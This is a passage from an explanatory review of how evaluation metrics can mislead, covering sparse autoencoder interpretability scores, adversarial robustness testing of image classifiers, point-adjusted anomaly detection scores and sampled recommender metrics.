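On automated interpretability, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every score, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match them. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest on causal editing and the frozen decoder on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

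The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started perpendicular to a real feature could reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the reachable cosine to about 0.31. Under that limit, probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so this turning explains at most part of the result.

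The choice of baseline matters even more for automated interpretability, because the score depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder could still learn this in both decoder baselines. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The gap is substantial, but many random directions still looked interpretable.

Human readers can make the same mistake. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT. Annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. The sentences that activated a direction did have something in common, but this was not evidence that the model used that direction as a unit.

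The causal editing score gives 0.5 to an edit that changes nothing, because it averages a 0 for changing the intended fact with a 1 for preserving the others. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama 3, every version, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. Those comparisons provide little evidence about learned features because even the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing.

### Explanations that are too broad

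An interpretability score also depends on the formula that compares an explanation with a latent's activity. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 existing evaluation methods into a common framework. In this framework, each metric is computed from two lists, one recording how active a neuron or latent is on each input and the other recording whether each input fits the explanation.

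They illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the explanation. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

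| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that activates on pets, the explanations "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. Researchers commonly show people only the inputs that activate a feature most and ask whether the explanation fits, which effectively measures recall.

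Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the correct explanation's labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by also labeling random inputs, which imitates one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones. Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

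Most failures involve rare features. Suppose a latent is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and an overly broad explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. Compared with an exact explanation, its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because it still correctly predicts that the latent is inactive on the remaining 9,980 inputs. SAE latents are designed to activate rarely, so this is the normal case.

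Sampling can cause the same failure. To save money, researchers often compute the simulation correlation on a mixture of highly activating and random excerpts. In the example above, a sample of 25 random inputs has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 10 wrongly labelled inputs. In the experiments, extra labels lowered the ordinary correlation for 99.9% of real neurons, but they lowered the correlation on a mixed sample for only 60%.

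Passing these tests is a necessary condition, as passing the randomisation test was for saliency maps. As a positive control, Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, measuring how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones (a perfect score is 1). Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while correlation on a mixed sample scored 0.66.

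### Scoring without the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) built a blind baseline for automated interpretability, one that never reads the explanation, for fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents. The program that prepares the test puts an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating excerpts and 1.9 on activating ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number on non-activating excerpts, had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations.

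This does not show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen equalised the marks, one model's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. In a separate simulation test, on excerpts cut so that position gave no clue to the activations, another model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right explanation and 0.01 when it was given one for a different latent, so the explanation clearly mattered there. But a fuzzing accuracy of 84% is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

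Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of examples and other details of the procedure affected scores more than the SAE's design did. In simulation scores on a small Pythia model, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when researchers only reworded the explanation. This variation makes small differences hard to detect, but it can't explain why Heap and colleagues' random networks scored so far above the noise control.

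In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applied positive controls to SAEBench, a standard set of SAE scores. Scores should rise as an SAE trains, but two of them fell at some settings. Both measure what happens to simple classifiers when researchers switch off selected latents. On artificial data with known features, one of the two ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Range restriction also reduced agreement between scores, whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across very different SAEs and 0.08 across variants of one design. Chanin also estimated that a single run of automated interpretability can reliably detect differences as small as about 0.016, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 in the frozen-decoder experiment is barely measurable.

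### Where trained and random networks differ

Some earlier tests did separate trained networks from random ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one SAE on a one-layer transformer and another on a version with random weights. Many of the second SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also distinguished the two versions well, which fits their own finding that the gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in small models.

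In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare the way a word is. Researchers can also check the latents against known board positions, so the chess study was a more direct test than an interpretability score.

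The scores can also distinguish between methods applied to the same trained model. The post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that features from sparse coding, the approach behind SAEs, scored higher than every baseline tested on the smallest Pythia model.

A small gap between the average scores of trained and random networks would not show that SAEs fail to find learned features, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that they fail. Suppose that 80% of a trained model's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.85, while the other 20% represent abstract concepts and score 0.80 because they are harder to describe. The average is 0.84. A random network, which has learned nothing, would average 0.85 if it had only single-token latents, and so would appear slightly more interpretable than the trained model.

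## Adversarial robustness: scores that reflect a weak attack

The metrics discussed so far are averages over a fixed sample of texts, images or activations. A robustness score should describe the worst case, which a fixed sample is unlikely to contain. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, usually too little for people to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. A common limit, ε = 8/255, lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

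*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three reasons to measure resistance to such changes: attackers may exploit them, engineers need to know how a system behaves at its worst, and the gap between machine and human vision is very large on adversarial images. A classifier that outperforms people on ordinary images can often do no better than guessing on adversarial ones.

The target quantity is true robust accuracy:

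R = share of test images x for which f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε

where f is the classifier and y the correct label. Nobody can try every change. Even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 levels, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possibilities. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and report the accuracy that remains. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces this practice to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who popularised the name "robust accuracy" for accuracy under one particular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that, according to the gradient, most increases the classifier's error, while staying within the limit.

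### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If the attack succeeds on an image, the classifier is certainly not robust there. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it. Therefore

accuracy under attack = R + share of images where the attack missed an adversarial example

The last term can't be negative, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on R. This term is a confounder C in the first section's score model, and adding test images does not shrink it. A defence, meaning a method intended to make a classifier robust, can raise the score by increasing R or by making the attack miss more often.

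Suppose that an image is a single number, x = 0.495, and that the classifier is right whenever its margin, m(x) = 0.55 − x, is positive. An attack may change x by up to 0.1. The margin has a slope of −1, so a gradient-based attack increases x past 0.55 and succeeds. Now suppose that x is rounded up to the next hundredth before classification. The margin becomes a step function with a slope of zero at 0.495, so the attack leaves x unchanged and the test counts the image as robust. But x = 0.56 is within the allowed range and is still misclassified, with the same margin of −0.01 as before.

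### Seven of nine defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where a defence's design deprives the attack of useful gradients. The cause may be a step with no usable slope, like the rounding above, randomness that makes each gradient different, or a chain of computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

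Athalye and colleagues examined papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. They excluded two papers that offered proofs, and seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients. By restoring usable gradients, for example by averaging over a defense's randomness, they defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. The sample is small, but it includes every eligible paper at the conference, so cherry-picking can't explain the result.

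The table shows three of the defences at a limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical images before classifying it) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |

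The two defences that did not rely on obfuscation were based on adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. On the same task as thermometer encoding, adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy. The published score of 80% therefore made thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training look much better than adversarial training alone, when it was actually worse.

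The thermometer paper had already reported that adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. An attack with full access should do at least as well, and Athalye and colleagues list this contradiction among five warning signs.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a failing attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Many small steps should search more thoroughly than one |
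| An attack without access to the network beats one with full access | Extra information should not make an attacker weaker |
| Unlimited changes do not reduce accuracy to zero | The attack could turn the image into a picture of something else |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that the attack missed | Following a good gradient should work better than guessing |
| A much larger limit does not help the attack | Every change that was allowed before is still allowed |

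Every classifier must fail the test with unlimited changes, so this test is a positive control for the attack. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the five signs might not cover every case.

### A checklist that a defence could pass

Other researchers nevertheless used the signs as a checklist, and if a defence showed none of them, they concluded that its robustness did not come from obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample: parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations. Its inventors had reported that it passed all five checks.

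Popovic and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without the noise, using adversarial training for both. Under PGD with a limit of 4/255, one network had an accuracy of 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step of the attack, much of the noise cancelled out and the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, which showed that the noise had made the network easier to fool. The same reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons, across two network designs and two limits.

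The signs probably missed this because they detect an attack that has broken down, and the noise only weakened the attack. In the example above, the many-step attack still beat the one-step attack, which left an accuracy of 71.2%. Popovic and colleagues took the full checklist result from the inventors' paper and did not report repeating the checklist on their own networks. They recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but warn that some cases could still go undetected.

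A strong gradient can also point the wrong way. An attack usually tries to lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's at the same time. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, give an example in which these aims conflict. Lowering the correct class's score dominates and moves the attack to one end of the allowed range, where the classifier is still right, while the adversarial example lies at the other end. The usual warning signs don't reveal this problem. For six of the 17 defences Ma and colleagues tested, an attack that pursued the two aims separately brought accuracy more than 2 percentage points lower than the best single attack they had tried before.

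### CLEVER: a score without an attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted a robustness score that did not depend on any attack. They cited BLEU as a precedent because it does not depend on how a system produces its text. Their score, CLEVER, estimates the size of the smallest change to a given image that would fool a classifier.

Let g be the correct class's lead over a rival, and let L be the fastest rate at which this lead can shrink anywhere near the image. By a theorem, no change to the image smaller than g/L can erase the lead. For example, if the lead is 2 and the maximum rate is 4, the classifier is safe against any change smaller than 0.5.

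L is the size of the steepest gradient in the region, which takes too much computation to find exactly in a large network. CLEVER estimates it by measuring the gradient at 500 batches of 1,024 random points, keeping the largest value from each batch and fitting a distribution suited to maxima. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high and the guarantee is lost.

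Goodfellow's counterexample is a staircase like the one above. Every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score. The theorem does not cover functions with sudden jumps, but it does apply if each jump is replaced with a very steep ramp, which hardly changes the outcome. If the ramps take up one part in 100 million of a one-dimensional range, 512,000 random points have about a 0.5% chance of hitting one.

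Some of Weng and colleagues' own results also violated the bound. For 25% of the images in one test on the Inception-v3 classifier, CLEVER's supposed minimum was larger than a change that had already fooled the network. Weng and colleagues noted that the differences were fairly small, and the share was at most 4% for two other networks.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies to Goodfellow that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works and can ignore the rounding step when computing gradients. When they did this for a network that first reduced the number of colour levels, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer inflated it. This answers the staircase example for users who know about the rounding step. Goodfellow had already allowed for such users and was also concerned about silent failures, in which numerical rounding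 inside a network reduces the gradient to zero and CLEVER gives no warning. Users of a ready-made tool may be especially exposed to this, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents CLEVER as one of its built-in metrics.

### Stronger attacks and proofs

True robust accuracy lies between two quantities that researchers can compute:

certified accuracy ≤ R ≤ accuracy under attack

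A better attack lowers the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, including one that uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The variety matters because one defended network had 89% accuracy under one of the attacks and 0% under another.

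Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. All but one had lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the correlation between published and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.65, but it is −0.38 among the ten with the highest published scores. Ten models are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but the published scores were clearly a poor guide to the best defence. Picking the highest scores also tends to pick the models whose original attacks failed most badly. Three of the top four did worse under AutoAttack than Madry and colleagues' original adversarially trained model.

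That model's accuracy under attack fell only from 47% to 44%, and many other adversarially trained models also lost less than 5 points. This metric was therefore fairly informative when attacks worked about equally well on all the models in a comparison, much as BLEU works best for comparing systems of similar design.

AutoAttack isn't suited to every defence, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all 13 defences they examined, at least partially, and reduced most to the accuracy of a baseline model. Many of the original evaluations had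 reused an attack that was adaptive for some earlier defence. No single strategy worked on all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be automated. The accuracy measured under an adaptive attack is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. How tight that bound is depends on the attacker's skill and effort, and designers who test their own defence have little incentive to break it.

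Certification gives a lower bound on R by proving, for individual images, that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer. The bound is the share of images that the classifier gets right with such a proof, and no future attack within the same limit can overturn it. Croce and Hein cite a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, which leaves little doubt about the value of R.

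Certification has greater drawbacks on harder images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 model with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. These figures pin down the model's true robust accuracy to within half a percentage point, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 94% for the leading adversarially trained model. Another method, randomised smoothing, proves robustness by combining a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it requires a lot of computation, and its guarantees typically cover only small changes, excluding larger ones that people would still fail to notice.

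### Robustness evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 73.71% accurate under attack, compared with 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' 2018 model and 0% for an ordinary network. Scores on robustness benchmarks can also rise with models' general capability, but a weak attack can overestimate robustness at any level of capability.

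Besides accuracy under AutoAttack, RobustBench now lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and it invites researchers to submit adaptive evaluations. The extra column changes the verdict on MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The table shows three networks with and without MeanSparse.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
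|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same task with 100 classes) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appeared to make all three networks more robust until someone used an attack that accounted for the operation it adds. The scores are all upper bounds on robustness, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, but there is no longer evidence that it helps.

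AutoAttack, the standard suite, can also overestimate the robustness of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened. It evaluates its own defence with exact gradients averaged over random draws, but uses a version of AutoAttack to compare it with adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the evaluation literature, describes the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving" and reports that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some training settings.

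Adversarial robustness itself is also unsolved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that robustness to small changes remains largely out of reach and that many evaluations still lack rigour. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds no defence that is scalable, provable and robust in practice.

Automation may make adaptive attacks easier to carry out. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They tested whether language-model agents could break defences on their own, given each paper and its code. One agent broke 75% of simplified teaching versions but only 13% of real research implementations, and the best result on the real ones was 21%. Those agents used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are probably out of date. If newer agents can break real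 defences reliably, Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion about automation will no longer hold, and reviewers could test a defence without relying on its designers' attack.

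## Scoring rules that reward systems with no skill

A robustness score can be too high because the attack used to measure it is too weak. In other fields, the scoring rule itself gives credit to systems that guess at random, do nothing or repeat one answer. Scoring such a no-skill baseline takes very little work, but researchers in anomaly detection, recommendation and agent testing had widely adopted their scores before anyone published a comparison with one.

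### One flagged point, one whole segment

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a server's temperature taken every minute. An anomaly detector scores each point and flags those with scores above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous, recall is the share of anomalous points that are flagged, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

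Anomalies often last for many points. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment, a rule that credits a detector with a whole anomalous segment if it flags any point inside it. As *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, the idea was that an operator who receives one alert can examine the surrounding data and find the rest of the anomaly.

The rule is very generous to random guessing. If a detector flags a share q of all points at random, and each anomalous segment is L points long, then

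adjusted recall = 1 − (1 − q)^L

because the detector misses a segment only if it misses every point in it. If a share π of all points is anomalous, then

adjusted precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × q)

Suppose anomalous segments are 100 points long, 10% of points are anomalous and the detector flags 3% of points at random. It flags at least one point in 95% of the segments and gets credit for every point in them, while each false alarm counts as a single point. The table shows this case and two others with the same share of anomalous points.

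| Segment length | Points flagged at random | Adjusted recall | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 | Point-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A detector that perfectly marked eight out of ten segments and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.89, but random guessing scores higher when segments are 1,000 points long.

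Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), tested random anomaly scores on five standard datasets: two from water systems (SWaT and WADI), two from NASA spacecraft (SMAP and MSL) and one from servers (SMD). With point adjustment, the random scores had an F1 of 0.93 to 0.97 on four datasets and 0.80 on SMD, enough to rank with the best published methods. Without point adjustment, their F1 was 0.08 to 0.23.

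Kim and colleagues also scored an untrained neural network, which amounts to a randomisation test. Without point adjustment, its F1 was comparable to that of existing methods. The adjusted scores had therefore hidden how little evidence there was that those methods worked on these datasets.

The operator's argument for point adjustment is still reasonable, since one alert per incident may be all an engineer needs. The problem is that point adjustment counts a hit as L correct points but a false alarm as only one wrong point. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) therefore counts each anomalous segment as a single event. In a series of 100,000 points like the one in the middle row, the random detector would then have 95 hits and about 2,700 false alarms, a precision of around 3%. *TimeSeriesBench* also describes a version that credits an alert only if it comes soon after the anomaly starts. With a limit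 of ten points, the random detector's recall in the same example falls from 0.95 to 0.26. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it.

### An audit of the replacements

By 2026, researchers had mostly moved to newer metrics. That July, *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could do well on those too. Most of the earlier evidence for the newer metrics came from the people who had proposed them.

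Lyu used the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly that typically covers 0.34% of the points. The reference for each series and metric was the best score among six real detectors. The no-skill pool contained 41 attempts per series: ten of noise, ten random walks (where each value is the previous one plus a random step), ten single spikes at random times, ten sets of regularly spaced spikes and one constant. Lyu called a metric inflated on a series if the best of N attempts reached at least 90% of the reference, and gameable if this happened on at least a quarter of the series.

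Affiliation F1 gives credit for flagging points near an anomaly. ROC-AUC (AUROC) is the chance that an anomalous point scores higher than a normal one. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. The VUS versions of ROC-AUC and PR-AUC add a tolerance around the edges of each anomaly and average the score over several tolerance widths.

| Metric | Series inflated, one attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
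|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC-AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K (K = 50) | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| PR-AUC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Point-adjusted F1 could be gamed almost from the start, but none of its replacements could be gamed with a single random attempt. The replacements therefore fixed the original problem for anyone who runs a detector once and reports the result.

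Researchers often run a method with several random seeds, and some report only the best. If each attempt has an independent chance p of reaching the threshold, the best of N attempts reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

For affiliation F1, p = 0.11, so this gives 30% for three attempts, 69% for ten and 99% for 41, close to what Lyu observed. When only the best of 41 attempts was reported, affiliation F1 was inflated on 98% of series, compared with about 76% for point-adjusted F1, the metric it was meant to improve on.

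For PR-AUC, if each random attempt had an independent 2% chance of success on every series (p = 0.02), 41 attempts would succeed at least once on 56% of the series, but the observed figure was 8%. Random attempts must therefore have succeeded repeatedly on the same few series and almost never on the others. Lyu found that the real detectors had also scored close to zero on those few series, so a random attempt needed only a very low score to match them.

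### Why precision resists repeated guessing

A random walk changes little over the length of a short anomaly, so all the anomaly's points get roughly the same score. That score might fall anywhere among the scores of the normal points, so the ROC-AUC of one random walk can be almost anything from 0 to 1. If every value is equally likely, a tenth of random walks exceed 0.9, and the best of ten does so 65% of the time. Lyu's pool had ten random walks per series, and ROC-AUC was inflated on 60% of series.

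One of these walks can get a high ROC-AUC by luck, but its PR-AUC will still be low. Suppose a walk puts the anomaly in the top 10% of scores, for a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. To catch the anomaly, a user would also have to flag 10% of the normal points. The flagged normal points outnumber the anomalous ones by about 30 to 1, so precision is only 3%. In Lyu's pool, the best random attempt had a median PR-AUC of 0.03, while the best real detector had a median of 0.51.

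Affiliation F1 is inflated because it rewards alerts for being close to an anomaly, and randomly scattered alerts are usually close enough to count. A single random attempt had a median score of 0.68. When Lyu took a detector that found the anomaly and shifted its output by four times the typical anomaly's length, its affiliation F1 stayed near the best detector's. The same was true of the ROC measures for shifts of up to two lengths, and of the remaining metrics for shifts of up to half a length.

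On the series where random attempts matched the real detectors on affiliation F1 or the ROC measures, the real detectors typically scored 0.97 to 1.00. The pattern is therefore probably not due to weak real detectors, which would have been easy to match.

Lyu repeated the audit on five more benchmarks. One of them, PSM, had only one series, too few to calculate a meaningful rate. For the other four, the table gives the share of series whose scores were inflated by taking the best of 41 attempts.

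| Benchmark | Series | Typical share of anomalous points | Affiliation F1 | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | 40 | 2.1% | 85% | 42% | 5% |
| SMD | 28 | 3.3% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| MSL | 22 | 6.6% | 77% | 41% | 9% |
| NAB | 52 | 10.0% | 60% | 62% | 25% |

The real detectors did best on SMD, where random attempts rarely matched them. On NAB, even VUS-PR reached the gameable threshold. A tenth of NAB's points are anomalous, which raises the precision of random guessing, though MSL's results show that this is not the only factor. With only a single attempt, no replacement metric was gameable on any benchmark.

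The best-of-N results are a worst case because Lyu chose the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who picks one seed for a whole benchmark gains much less. If random ROC-AUC values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average over 250 series has a standard deviation of only 0.02, and the best of 41 such averages would be about 0.54. The risk of inflated scores is greatest in papers that report only a few series or tune each one separately. Lyu recommends that authors disclose N and prefer precision–recall measures.

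The choice of metric can matter even when no one picks random seeds to get a favorable result. The replacement metrics ranked the six real detectors in a fairly similar order overall, but on 84% of series they did not all rank the same detector first. This figure is rough because it is based on only six detectors.

Another remedy is to subtract what chance would give. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies this to VUS-type scores, using a correction long familiar from clustering:

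adjusted score = (V − E[V_random]) / (V_max − E[V_random])

where V is the raw score, V_max is the score of a perfect system and E[V_random] is the average score of a random one. A random detector now averages 0, so readers can see at once whether a score means anything. The formula removes the average but leaves the spread, however. In Lyu's audit, VUS-ROC had a typical chance level of 0.60, and the best random attempt typically scored 0.92. After adjustment, that attempt would still score 0.80.

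### Ranking one item against a hundred

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, for each user. To test it, researchers hide one item that each user chose and check where the system ranks it. Recall@10 is the share of users whose hidden item is in the top ten.

Ranking a large catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many papers ranked the hidden item against a random sample of other items, often 100. Krichene and Rendle showed in 2020 that this shortcut changes what the metric measures, and they summarise that work in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*.

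If an item's true rank is r in a catalogue of n, a randomly drawn competitor ranks above it with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). With m competitors, the sampled rank is therefore 1 plus a binomial variable with m trials and that probability. The table applies this to a catalogue of 10,000 items and a sample of 100.

| True rank | Average number of sampled items above it | Chance of reaching the sampled top ten | In the true top ten? |
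|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| 100 | 1 | Almost 100% | No |
| 500 | 5 | 97% | No |
| 1,000 | 10 | 45% | No |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2% | No |

Sampled Recall@10 gives an item ranked 100th the same score as one ranked first, although few users would scroll down to the 100th item. It also inflates the score of a system with no skill. A recommender that orders items at random has a true Recall@10 of 0.1% but a sampled Recall@10 of about 10%.

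More seriously, sampling can reverse comparisons. Krichene and Rendle constructed three recommenders and tested each on five users with a catalogue of 10,000 items. Average precision here is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the relevant item, so it mostly rewards placing relevant items very near the top.

| Recommender | True ranks of the hidden items | True average precision | Sampled average precision | True Recall@10 | Sampled Recall@10 |
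|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

C is the only recommender that puts anything in a user's top ten, yet it has the lowest sampled average precision. The order also depends on the sample size, with A leading at 200 sampled items and C leading at 500. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the sampled average itself is wrong. In the score model, bC is large and e is small. ROC-AUC is the exception, because sampling doesn't change its expected value. But it counts a move from rank 101 to 100 as much as a move from 2 to 1, so people who care about the top of the list avoid it.

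Krichene and Rendle found the same reversal with real algorithms on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, where the sampled metrics ranked the worst recommender first. Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, compared four neural recommenders on five datasets. They tried uniform sampling and sampling by popularity, which many papers had used hoping for a more realistic test. Neither method reproduced, on every dataset, the ranking of models obtained by scoring against all items. Their standard was strict, since a swap between two nearly equal models counted as a failure.

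Some of the reversals were large. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) compared one implementation of BERT4Rec, a neural recommender, with a much simpler matrix factorisation method on data from the games shop Steam. On sampled Recall@10, BERT4Rec scored a third lower (0.23 against 0.35). When the researchers ranked all 13,044 games, it scored almost twice as high (0.074 against 0.040).

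Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*, measured how closely sampled results agree with full results. They ranked eight recommenders in 23 categories of Amazon products by the precision of their top ten recommendations. The average rank correlation between the sampled and full results was 0.67 with ten uniformly sampled items and 0.80 with 100. When items were sampled by popularity, increasing the sample from ten to 100 raised the correlation only from 0.57 to 0.61. A sampled metric therefore gives some information about how a varied group of systems ranks, but it is a poor basis for naming the best one.

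### Correcting a sampled rank

Li and colleagues showed in 2020 that sampled recall at one cut-off closely tracks full recall at a much deeper cut-off. In the example above, sampled Recall@10 behaves roughly like full Recall@1,000. Reporting it as full Recall@1,000 would not mislead readers, but few applications need to know whether an item is in the top thousand.

Krichene and Rendle proposed to estimate the true rank before computing the metric. If the sampled rank is r̃, an unbiased estimate of the true rank is

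r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m

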